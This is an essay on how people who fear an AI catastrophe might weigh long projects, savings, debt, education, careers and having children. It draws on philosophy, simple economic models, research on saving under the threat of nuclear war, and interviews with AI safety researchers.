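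The philosopher Mark Johnston turned this puzzle into an objection in Boston Review. Suppose people can live valuable lives only if other valuable lives follow. Nobody follows the last generation, so its members don't live valuable lives. But then no valuable lives follow their parents' generation either, and the same reasoning applies all the way back. Since humanity will certainly end some day, it would follow that no life has ever been valuable. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, in which each investor's return comes from later investors. He concludes that many human joys, such as eating, talking or listening to music, must be worth having whatever comes later.

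The objection defeats the claim that value depends entirely on the future, but Scheffler could say instead that it depends partly on the future. Suppose each generation's lives have 60 points of value on their own and gain up to 40 more from the next generation, in proportion to how valuable its lives are. The last generation then scores 60, the one before it scores 60 + 0.4 × 60 = 84, and the two before that score about 94 and 97. Only the last few generations lose much. On this view Alvy should do his homework, but someone who expects the end within her own lifetime may really have lost something.

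Travis Timmerman, in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, thinks someone who learns that humanity will end may lose less than Scheffler's examples suggest. He imagines Alice, an artist carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. Nobody may photograph it, the visitors won't discuss it with anyone else, and it will melt by dawn. While carving, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same people will enjoy the sculpture just as much as before, so Timmerman thinks it would be a mistake for her to value her work less because the tradition of sculpture will die out. He admits that reasonable people could disagree. The example is convincing for something made for one night, but it would be less convincing if Alice were training apprentices.

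Timmerman also argues that people can replace the projects they lose. Most common jobs serve people alive now, and a cancer researcher could turn to fighting extreme poverty, where she might save hundreds of lives. If her new projects are as valuable as the old ones would have been, her life is no worse overall, though she can still reasonably grieve. Timmerman compares her to a family who study art for years before a trip to the Louvre, which burns down the night before their visit. They go cycling instead and have a better holiday than the one they planned, but still have reason to regret what they missed.

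He limits this argument to people who have many years left in a society that still works. A pessimist who expects an AI catastrophe within five years can count on neither, and she may have no time to learn a new profession. The catastrophe would also kill her and her friends, while Scheffler deliberately gives everyone in his infertile world a full life. Much of what she stands to lose is therefore what anyone loses by dying young.

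### Which activities need a future

According to Scheffler, a project is most at risk of losing its value if success may be far off or if its value lies in benefiting many people over a long time. Research meant for those who come later often has both features. Relieving severe pain, by contrast, would matter just as much on humanity's last day as on any other.

Friendship depends relatively little on humanity's future. Scheffler expects it to remain important in an infertile world and perhaps to become more so, though friends also need interests outside the friendship, and those might suffer. Learning for its own sake depends on the future only to the extent that the learner hopes to add to a body of knowledge or pass it on. Someone who studies quantum mechanics just to understand it can achieve that goal even if humanity ends soon afterward.

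Raising a child combines preparation that is mostly for later, such as piano scales and exam practice, with things that are worth doing at the time, such as bedtime stories. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Ruby Bloom describes having recently become a parent and not knowing whether the child will reach adolescence. Bloom's wife wrote to their daughter that she couldn't promise a good world but hoped to give her "a good childhood". Parents can do that even if the child never reaches adulthood.

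The philosopher Kieran Setiya distinguishes telic activities, which aim at completion, from atelic ones, which don't. Building a house is telic, while going for a walk or spending time with friends is atelic. A catastrophe can leave a house half built, but someone who has walked for ten minutes has already had a walk. *The Meaning of Life; or, How to Avoid the Midlife Crisis* quotes his advice to keep pursuing goals, but for the sake of the pursuit: "solve the problem or seek the truth in order to be at work".

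Whether a project aims at completion doesn't determine how much it depends on the future. Alice's sculpture is telic, but it needs only one night. Keeping a dying language alive is atelic, since nobody ever finishes doing it, but much of its point is for people to speak the language later. A pessimist who wants her life to depend less on the future could therefore choose goals she can reach soon, as well as activities without goals.

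Setiya's advice has limits. *Against Seizing the Day* (2021) argues that atelic activities can't make a life meaningful without success in valuable, future-directed projects. If that is right, a person can't make up for the loss of such projects by taking more walks. The advice also suits some kinds of work better than others. An alignment researcher who values only the activity of solving problems has no reason to drop an enjoyable method for one more likely to prevent a catastrophe.

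### From certain to probable extinction

The people in Scheffler's two cases know that the end is coming, and in the asteroid case nobody can stop it. A pessimist about AI thinks only that catastrophe is likely. Suppose she puts its chance at 50 percent and wonders whether this halves her reason for a long project, leaves it whole or removes it. That depends on how much of the project's value needs a future. Write d for that share and p for the chance that humanity survives long enough:

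Share of the value she can expect = 1 − d × (1 − p)

The shares in the table are invented, and other people might choose quite different ones.

| Activity | Share that needs a future | Expected value at a 50% chance of survival | Expected value at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research meant for successors | 90% | 55% | 19% |
| Raising a child | 50% | 75% | 55% |
| Learning for its own sake | 20% | 90% | 82% |
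| Friendship | 10% | 95% | 91% |
| Relief of present pain | 0% | 100% | 100% |

A 50 percent chance of catastrophe halves the reason to pursue a project only if all the project's value lies in the future, as when a forester plants oaks for people a century from now. If the oaks are worth 100 units when humanity survives, their expected value is 50. She should still prefer them to a vegetable garden worth 40 now, but not to one worth 60. The risk doesn't affect a choice between oaks and slow-growing pines for the same people, because it halves the expected value of both.

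The expected date of the catastrophe also matters. If it has a 50 percent chance of happening within 25 years, and the risk is the same each year, a project that takes five years to pay off has an 87 percent chance of doing so, while one that takes fifty years has a 25 percent chance.

A 50 percent chance that humanity will end might remove all reason to start long projects for someone who wanted a guarantee that her work would last, but nobody has ever had that guarantee. Builders began Cologne Cathedral in 1248, work stopped for almost three centuries, and their successors finished it only in 1880. The early builders didn't need to know that it would be finished, because they had the choir ready by 1322 and people worshipped there for centuries beside an unfinished building. A pessimist can plan long work in the same way, so that each part is useful even if nobody completes the next. This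 doesn't work for projects such as bridges, which are useless until they are finished.

None of this predicts how she will feel. Someone who gives humanity an even chance of surviving might lose all her enthusiasm for planting oaks, or none of it. But if the calculation is right, losing all of it would be an overreaction.

If extinction is only probable, people also keep duties that certain extinction would cancel. Timmerman notes that a doomed generation would have no moral reason to save resources for later people, and could burn as much fuel as it liked. At a 50 percent chance of survival, that reason keeps about half its strength. The pessimist can also try to prevent the catastrophe she fears, a long project that is valuable because of the danger, whereas nobody in Scheffler's asteroid case can save the earth.

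### Carrying on under the bomb

In his 1948 essay "On Living in an Atomic Age", C. S. Lewis, the Christian writer and literary scholar, advised readers to live with the threat of the atomic bomb as people had lived when plague regularly struck London or Vikings raided the coast. He argued that his readers had been certain to die before the bomb was invented, and that it only added one more way to die. If the bomb came, he wanted them to be working, reading, bathing their children or playing darts with friends, rather than huddling in fear.

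Lewis expected the objection that the bomb was different because it could end civilisation. He answered that, according to science, the universe would eventually run down, so anyone who thought such an end made life pointless should have been worried long before 1945. But if the value of a life today depends partly on the next few generations, an end in billions of years reduces it by almost nothing, while an end in ten years could reduce it a good deal. Lewis also believed that there was something beyond nature, a comfort that Scheffler's argument assumes people don't have. Lewis's advice doesn't depend on either the reply about the universe or this belief, because most things on his list hardly depend on the future.

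A more serious objection is that "carry on" can become an excuse for doing nothing about the danger. Someone in the sixteenth century could do little against the plague, but people build bombs and AI systems and can stop building them. If everyone who feared the bomb had gone back to ordinary life, nobody would have campaigned for test bans. Lewis could fairly reply that preventing a war is work, which is on his list, and that he only wanted to stop fear from ruling people's minds. But his essay doesn't help a reader decide how much time to give to prevention, and someone who finds the subject painful may choose to give none because that is most comfortable.

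Bloom's *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* questions whether someone who believes in doom but never thinks about it is any better off than someone who doesn't believe in it. But Bloom doesn't recommend thinking about it constantly, and distinguishes "harvesting" value now from "sowing" for later. Most of the value may lie in the future, because the future could be very large. Bloom argues that people should still harvest some now, since they need it to work well, the future may not come, and someone who never enjoys anything may lose sight of what she is working for. Bloom compares giving up on the present to losing $999,000 of $1 million in a fire and then burning the last $1,000.

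Bloom thinks that likely doom should in theory shift the balance towards the present, but that in practice the balance depends mostly on what each person needs. To see how large the shift might be, suppose a woman has 30 free hours a week, and doubling the time she gives to either harvesting or sowing always adds the same amount of value. If survival were certain, she would do best to spend 15 hours on each. At a 50 percent chance of survival, she should harvest for 20 hours and sow for 10, and at 10 percent, about 27 and 3. Even then she shouldn't stop sowing, because the first few hours of it do the most good.

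The example treats the chance of survival as fixed. Work to prevent the catastrophe also aims at a later benefit, but its value doesn't shrink in proportion to the chance of survival, because the work can raise that chance. If she wants more time for prevention, she can take it first from preparations that are useful only if humanity survives and don't help it survive, and leave her evenings with friends as they are.

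## Savings, children, study and work under an uncertain future

Saving for old age is useful only if humanity survives that long. In November 2026 Business Insider asked six AI safety researchers how likely they thought a catastrophe was and how they managed their money. The table is based on accounts of these interviews in Ημέρα and Mint.

| Researcher | Estimate of the risk | Decision | Reason |
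|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | Extinction, 99.9% within a century unless humanity changes course | Pays the maximum into his pension | Would rather not be poor if he survives |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Catastrophe or extinction, about 70% in his lifetime | Plans for retirement much as he otherwise would | A normal future may still come, and his family is more secure |
| Nate Soares | Extinction, over 50% within ten years | Has paid nothing into his retirement account for about ten years | Doubts that humanity has ten years left |
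| David Krueger | Extinction, over 50%, possibly within five years | Spends no time on retirement planning and chose not to have children | Has devoted his life to reducing the risk |
| Adam Gleave | Catastrophe or extinction, 15% within several decades | Saves more than before | AI may take away his income |
| Andreas Kirsch | A catastrophe on the scale of Covid-19 quite likely within five years without precautions, extinction possible | Has changed nothing | The future is very uncertain, and people can still influence it |

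These decisions don't track the estimates. Yampolskiy gives the highest estimate and saves as much as he can, while Soares and Krueger, who give lower ones, don't. This is partly because the six are not all forecasting the same event. Covid-19 left more than 99 percent of people alive but many of them short of money, so Kirsch's forecast is a reason to have savings.

### How much to save for a doubtful future

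A simple model from economics shows how far a person's chance of survival should change her saving. Suppose she divides her wealth between the present and old age, earns no interest, and has a chance s of being alive in old age. Suppose also that her wellbeing depends on the logarithm of what she spends, so every doubling of her spending adds the same amount. If she saves a fraction k of her wealth, the value she can expect is:

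ln(1 − k) + s × ln(k)

She has saved the right amount when one more dollar would cost her as much now as it adds later, allowing for the chance that she never spends it. This happens when 1 ÷ (1 − k) = s ÷ k, which gives:

Best fraction to save = s ÷ (1 + s)

The table also covers someone who minds poverty more. When her spending doubles, an extra dollar is worth an eighth as much to her, rather than half as much. For her, the cube root of s replaces s in the formula.

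| Chance of being alive in old age | Share saved, logarithmic wellbeing | Share saved by someone who minds poverty more |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% | 44% |
| 25% | 20% | 39% |
| 10% | 9% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9% |

Yampolskiy told Business Insider that a 99.9 percent risk leaves a 0.1 percent chance of survival, and that he would prefer not to be poor if he survived. Assuming logarithmic utility, he should save 0.1 percent of his wealth, or about $5,000 if he had $5 million to spend over his lifetime. His reason justifies saving something, but not a lot unless he is unusually afraid of poverty.

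He has a better argument, because his 99.9 percent covers a whole century and he will presumably retire long before it ends. If the risk is the same every year, humanity has about a 25 percent chance of lasting another twenty years, and he should save a fifth of his wealth even on the logarithmic assumption. The chance of lasting ten years is then about 50 percent, which is close to Soares's estimate. Although only one of the two men pays into a pension, they may hardly disagree about the next decade.

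Yampolskiy is also well off and avoids luxuries. In the model, rich and poor people save the same share, so wealth alone doesn't justify saving a larger one. But if he wants nothing else that the money could buy, he gives up almost nothing by saving it, and even a 0.1 percent chance of needing it is enough reason to save. He could also give the money to people trying to reduce the risk, which might be a better use of it if they have any real chance of succeeding.

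### Income, wealth and family

Most people expect some income in old age, from a state pension or from working longer. The best amount to save is then:

(s × income now − income later) ÷ (1 + s)

Suppose someone earns 100 now and expects to earn 40 later. If she is certain to survive, she should save 30. Gleave's 15 percent risk of catastrophe reduces this to 24. But if she also thinks there is an even chance that AI will wipe out her later income, she should save about 39. The risk to her income raises her savings by more than the risk of catastrophe lowers them, so Gleave's decision to save more makes sense even though he takes the risk of extinction seriously.

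His investments follow the same reasoning. About half of his portfolio is in global index funds. The rest includes shares in memory chip makers and in CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI. If AI takes over his work, these shares will probably be worth a lot when he can no longer earn a salary. If AI disappoints, he will lose money on them but will have many years of earnings to make it back. Yampolskiy, by contrast, refuses to invest directly in laboratories that develop advanced AI.

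Elon Musk reaches the opposite conclusion from the same technology, because he expects AI to create so much wealth that nobody will need savings. In the formula, this means a very high income later. Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen* reports that Olivia Mitchell, a pension researcher at the Wharton School, replied that greater wealth doesn't guarantee everyone a share. Ordinary savers can't know whether they would benefit.

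Soares's decision not to save for retirement is weaker evidence of his beliefs than the headlines imply. In *What does it do to your daily life*, Soares and Yudkowsky confirm that neither of them pays into a retirement account, but add that they could retire tomorrow without financial trouble even if the world lasted into their old age. They therefore don't consider the question very informative. The formula supports them, since a person who earns 100 now and already has 100 set aside should add nothing even if she is certain to survive. With 60 set aside, she should add 20 if she is certain to survive and nothing if her chance is even.

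Soares doesn't need to save today because he is wealthy, but his wealth may not explain why he stopped. In 2014 he left the technology industry for a third of his previous salary, and that pay cut could have ended his contributions whatever he believed. Mint's *‘I don't save for retirement now’* attributes the decision to doubts that he would live to need the money. Several of these reasons probably contributed.

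Mowshowitz thinks survival is perhaps 30 percent likely. On the logarithmic assumption, he should then save 23 percent of his wealth, less than half of what he would save in a secure world. Yet he says he plans much as he would otherwise, partly because savings already give him and his family security and peace of mind, whether or not anyone reaches old age. If that benefit counts for as much as the money's later use, the best share to save rises to 37.5 percent.

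Krueger may simply be short of time. Comparing pension funds would take him away from work he considers more urgent, and he may have savings even if he spends no time on planning. The six decisions come from people with different incomes, dependants and uses for their time, so they don't form a scale from denial to conviction.

### Spending everything and borrowing more

*You can't really bet on doom* describes what it would make sense to do if doom were certain: empty the pension, remortgage the house and spend the next five years on pleasure. Some people have partly followed this course. In a Business Insider article by Rob Price, which Huxiu republished in Chinese, Daniel Kokotajlo said that he has less money each year than the year before. An AI researcher whom the article calls Henry had sworn off dating and gave a third of his income to AI safety nonprofits. He was also building a shelter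 against engineered germs, with three years' food, for less than $10,000.

Critics sometimes ask why pessimists don't take out huge loans that they expect never to repay. Soares and Yudkowsky answer that no bank would lend to someone who admitted this plan, and that they won't lie about it. An honest borrower with a steady income might still get an ordinary loan. Suppose she earns 100 now, will earn 100 later if she survives, and thinks she has an even chance of surviving. If the loan is interest-free, she should borrow about 33. But if the debt doubles before it falls due, as it does in about ten years at 7 percent interest, she should borrow nothing, because the interest exactly offsets her even chance of never repaying.

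In *Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), Mowshowitz advises against debt for a similar reason. Someone who borrows until 2033 and means to repay has to start preparing now in case the world is still there then, so she can't spend much more than before. He makes an exception for mortgages, because a long loan at a low fixed rate is cheap and the borrower gets a house to live in.

He recommends saving for retirement, but prefers to think of it as building up assets that could be useful in any future. Americans can usually empty a retirement account early by paying income tax and a 10 percent penalty, so the money is still available in an emergency. He thinks the tax advantages outweigh the penalty before many years have passed, but the timing depends on tax rates, investment returns and employer contributions. If a saver pays 25 percent income tax both now and at withdrawal, earns 6 percent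 a year, and would pay 20 percent tax on each year's gains in an ordinary account, the retirement account takes about 13 years to overtake the ordinary one after the penalty. If her employer adds 50 cents to every dollar she pays in, the retirement account is ahead from the first day. Each 100 dollars of her pay becomes 150 dollars in the account, which leaves 97.50 after tax and the penalty, compared with 75 in the ordinary account.

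A commenter in the online discussion *No one in my org puts money in their pension* says that American law protects much of the money in retirement accounts from bankruptcy and, in some cases, from lawsuits. Means tests often exclude it too. This could help someone who takes career risks because she expects a short future.

### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

As a precedent, Mowshowitz mentions RAND Corporation employees who helped plan American nuclear strategy and are said to have paid nothing into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough. The war they expected never came, so any who had no other savings were left short of money in retirement. Their choice may still have been reasonable given what they knew, since the world came close to nuclear war more than once.

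Economists have looked for the same behaviour in whole populations. *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (Slemrod 1986) added a measure of the nuclear threat to a standard statistical model of American saving after the Second World War. Some tests used the Doomsday Clock, on which the editors of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists show how close they think the world is to disaster, and others used the amount of press coverage. In every version, people saved considerably less when the threat was greater, though Slemrod did not consider this conclusive.

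The Clock is a doubtful measure of what savers believed. Its editors had moved it only eleven times by the end of 1984, and many other influences on saving changed over the same decades. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, found that the public's beliefs about nuclear war had changed little in forty years. If so, changes in the Clock can't have affected saving by changing those beliefs. Fiske also described a friend with a one in three chance of dying of cancer, who understood the diagnosis but imagined her death mostly in the abstract. People may think about a frightening estimate just as abstractly and never let it affect their saving.

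Slemrod (1990), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, compared surveys from 19 rich countries in the early 1980s instead of using the Clock. A 10 percent increase in the share of people who thought a world war likely was associated with a private saving rate 4.1 percentage points lower. This is implausibly large as an effect of those people's fear alone. Suppose a country saves 10 percent of its income, and a tenth of its people, who had been saving at the average rate, start to expect war and stop saving. The country's saving rate would fall by only 1 percentage point, to 9 percent. Unless fear also rises among people who don't call war likely, some other difference between the countries must explain most of the gap.

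Better evidence comes from surveys of individuals. In 1983, 52 percent of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50 percent or higher, and by 1989 only 29 percent did. Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, analysed telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving and planned to save less relative to what they already saved. This remained true after the researchers adjusted for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. But both fears and savings were self-reported, and the surveys can't rule out that some unmeasured trait, such as a general distrust of the future, causes both the fear and the lower saving.

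Russett and colleagues (1994), in *Did Americans' Expectations of Nuclear War Reduce Their Savings*, then assembled a series of polls, which measure public expectations more directly than the Clock does. They found that expecting war reduced saving during much, but not all, of the period from 1948 to 1993. Other influences could clearly be stronger, since Americans saved a smaller share of their income in 1989 than in 1983, even though far fewer expected a war in 1989.

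Rawley Heimer, Kristian Myrseth and Raphael Schoenle studied beliefs about ordinary mortality in *YOLO: Mortality Beliefs and Household Finance Puzzles* (2019). They asked people how likely they were to survive various periods and compared the answers with official life tables. Young people underestimated their chances and old people overestimated them. In a model of lifetime saving, these beliefs led the young to save 26 percent less than they would with accurate beliefs, and retired people to spend their savings 27 percent more slowly. These percentages are model results rather than observed effects, but people's survival beliefs also correlated with how they actually saved.

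Expecting everyone to die should reduce saving more than expecting to die alone, because a parent who dies alone can leave her savings to her children. The effect of fear of AI on saving is harder to predict from these studies. Gleave's reason for saving more is that AI might take people's jobs and leave them alive with nothing to live on, which nobody expected of a nuclear war.

### Whether to live as though nothing had changed

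Mowshowitz sums up his advice as "Normal Life is Worth Living", even for someone with a very high P(doom). He argues that a normal future may still come, that people are calmer if they are ready for it, and that living as though there were no tomorrow is fun for a week or a month but soon feels empty. Even someone who expects catastrophe within ten years could suffer from debt and neglected health before then. A person whose affairs are in order is also better able to help if an opportunity comes.

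The savings model supports him, at least for moderate pessimists. Suppose a woman puts the chance of survival at 50 percent, so that she should save a third of her wealth. If she ignores the danger and saves half, the loss is equivalent to cutting her spending by 5.5 percent, both now and in old age. If she overreacts and saves as though the chance were only 10 percent, the loss is equivalent to a 20 percent cut. Ignoring the danger is therefore the smaller mistake, unless she is almost certain of catastrophe or money spent now could prevent it.

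He also compares AI with the threat of nuclear war, which he thinks should not radically change the life of anyone who can't affect it. The comparison is less convincing, because he calls the nuclear danger small but puts the danger from AI at about 70 percent. A risk of 70 percent can justify many changes to a life plan that a risk of 1 percent would not.

Belief can also spread through a group without good evidence. Mowshowitz recalls people in his circle who once made choices they couldn't undo because of confident expectations that made little sense, which they held largely because everyone around them did. He tells readers to work out their own estimate before they base a major decision on anyone's, including his. This advice is sound but hard to follow, since few people can judge the technical arguments. A practical substitute is to check whether a decision would still look reasonable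 if the estimate were half as high.

Soares is pessimistic but gives similar advice. Mint quotes him as saying "you do what you can and then you live a good life". *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he referred to C. S. Lewis's essay on the atomic bomb but changed the ending. If the bomb comes, he wants people to be lobbying their governments for treaties when it does.

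### Leaving university or a job

Alice Blair, who entered the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023, took permanent leave and told Forbes in 2025 that she had been afraid she might not live to graduate. Even on a forecast like Soares's, that fear is usually too strong. If there is a 50 percent chance of extinction within ten years and the risk is the same every year, a new student has a 76 percent chance of living through a four-year degree, and someone with one year left has a 93 percent chance. A student might have other reasons to leave. The degree may take decades to repay its cost, AI may make it worth less to employers, or the student may be offered urgent work. Blair went on to work for an AI safety organisation.

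To decide, a student can compare the two ways of being wrong. If she stays and the catastrophe comes, she will have spent her last years on something less useful or enjoyable than the alternative. If she leaves and it doesn't, she may spend decades without a degree. Write A for the first loss, B for the second, and p for the chance of catastrophe. She should leave if:

p > B ÷ (A + B)

If A is 10 and B is 40, she should leave only if p is above 80 percent. If the university would let her come back and that reduced B to 8, the threshold would drop to 44 percent, because she can be less certain about a decision that is easier to undo.

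This assumes that she will return while the university still holds her place. She can't conclude from two quiet years that the danger has passed, and she could keep postponing her return until it is too late. The time away is more useful for learning whether she is good at the work and whether anyone wants to employ her. She could decide before she leaves that she will return by a certain date unless she has a job in the field.

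The same test applies to a change of career. A programmer who tries safety research for a year can usually find another programming job, while a junior doctor who leaves her training may lose a place she spent years getting. Savings make a change easier to undo, because someone with a year's expenses in the bank can accept low pay for a while and leave if the work turns out badly. Someone who spends all her savings because she doesn't expect to reach old age may be unable to take a risk next year that she considers much more important than what she bought.

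She also has to consider the harm she might do. Mowshowitz warns that people who enter AI to help mostly end up making systems more capable, which he thinks makes the situation worse. She could leave such a job after three years, but she couldn't undo the work she had done. Choosing what to study is safer in this respect, though advice about it quickly goes out of date. In 2023, when AI systems couldn't yet do much programming on their own, Mowshowitz suggested learning to code if in doubt.

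Other considerations can outweigh reversibility. When Jacob Coxon was about to resign from Anthropic in September 2026, Soares advised him to consider organising his colleagues instead. This was the more reversible option, since Coxon could still have resigned later but could hardly have organised his colleagues after leaving. He quit anyway and posted a warning that reached a very wide audience. According to Gioino, Soares is now "super glad that he ignored my advice". One success doesn't show that resigning is usually better, but someone who always chooses the reversible option may never take an irreversible step that would have done more good.

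### Having children

Having a child can't be undone. A couple who wait can still change their minds, but only for a limited time, because fertility falls with age. In a 2004 model of fertility, Henri Leridon estimated that 91 percent of women who start trying to conceive naturally at 30 will do so within four years and have a live birth. At 35 the figure is 84 percent, and at 40 it is 64 percent. Waiting five years for better evidence about AI therefore lowers a 30-year-old woman's chance of having a child moderately, but a 37-year-old's much more. Some of the people in Price's article were freezing their eggs, which preserves some of the chance of having a child later but doesn't guarantee one.

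The two possible mistakes are also hard to compare. A couple who have a child and then face a catastrophe will suffer the worst fear a parent can have. A couple who stay childless because of AI and reach sixty in a world that survived may regret it for the rest of their lives. Krueger has accepted the second risk. Mowshowitz advises people to accept the first, because he thinks children make their parents' lives and the world better "even if the world then ends". He also doubts that childlessness frees much time for important work, since a person can do only so much creative work in a day. He would make an exception for the very few people who are uniquely placed to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

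Many people care most about whether having a child would be fair to the child. Mowshowitz says he would much rather exist for a short time than not at all. Suppose a child is equally likely to grow old or to die at eight after a happy childhood. Dying at eight would be terrible for her compared with living longer. But her parents could not have given her a longer life in a safe world, because their only alternative was not to have her. If even the short life would be worth living, it is hard to say that they wronged her by having her.

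For most of history, about half of all children died before they grew up, and few people today think that all those parents did wrong by having them. The comparison has limits, because those parents had little control over whether they had children, and a common practice can still be wrong. But it does show that an even chance of reaching adulthood is familiar enough in human experience that it doesn't by itself settle whether to have children.

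How the catastrophe would happen matters more to the child's interests than how early it would come. A sudden end would cut short a good life, while years of hunger or violence might make the child's life not worth living. Many philosophers also accept an asymmetry between the two cases, in which we have a strong reason not to create a miserable life but no comparable reason to create a happy one. Applied strictly to risks, this would forbid almost everyone to have children, since any child might turn out to be miserable. A more moderate version would forbid it only if a miserable life is likely enough. A pessimist who accepts that version needs to estimate how likely her child is to suffer badly before the end, which her P(doom) doesn't measure.

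If a child's life would probably be worth living, her interests neither rule out having her nor require it, so the parents can decide mainly by what they want from their own lives. Mowshowitz wouldn't hide the danger from his children, but he sees no use in telling them that they may not grow up. Adoption and fostering avoid the question of fairness almost entirely, because a child who already exists faces the same danger whoever brings her up.
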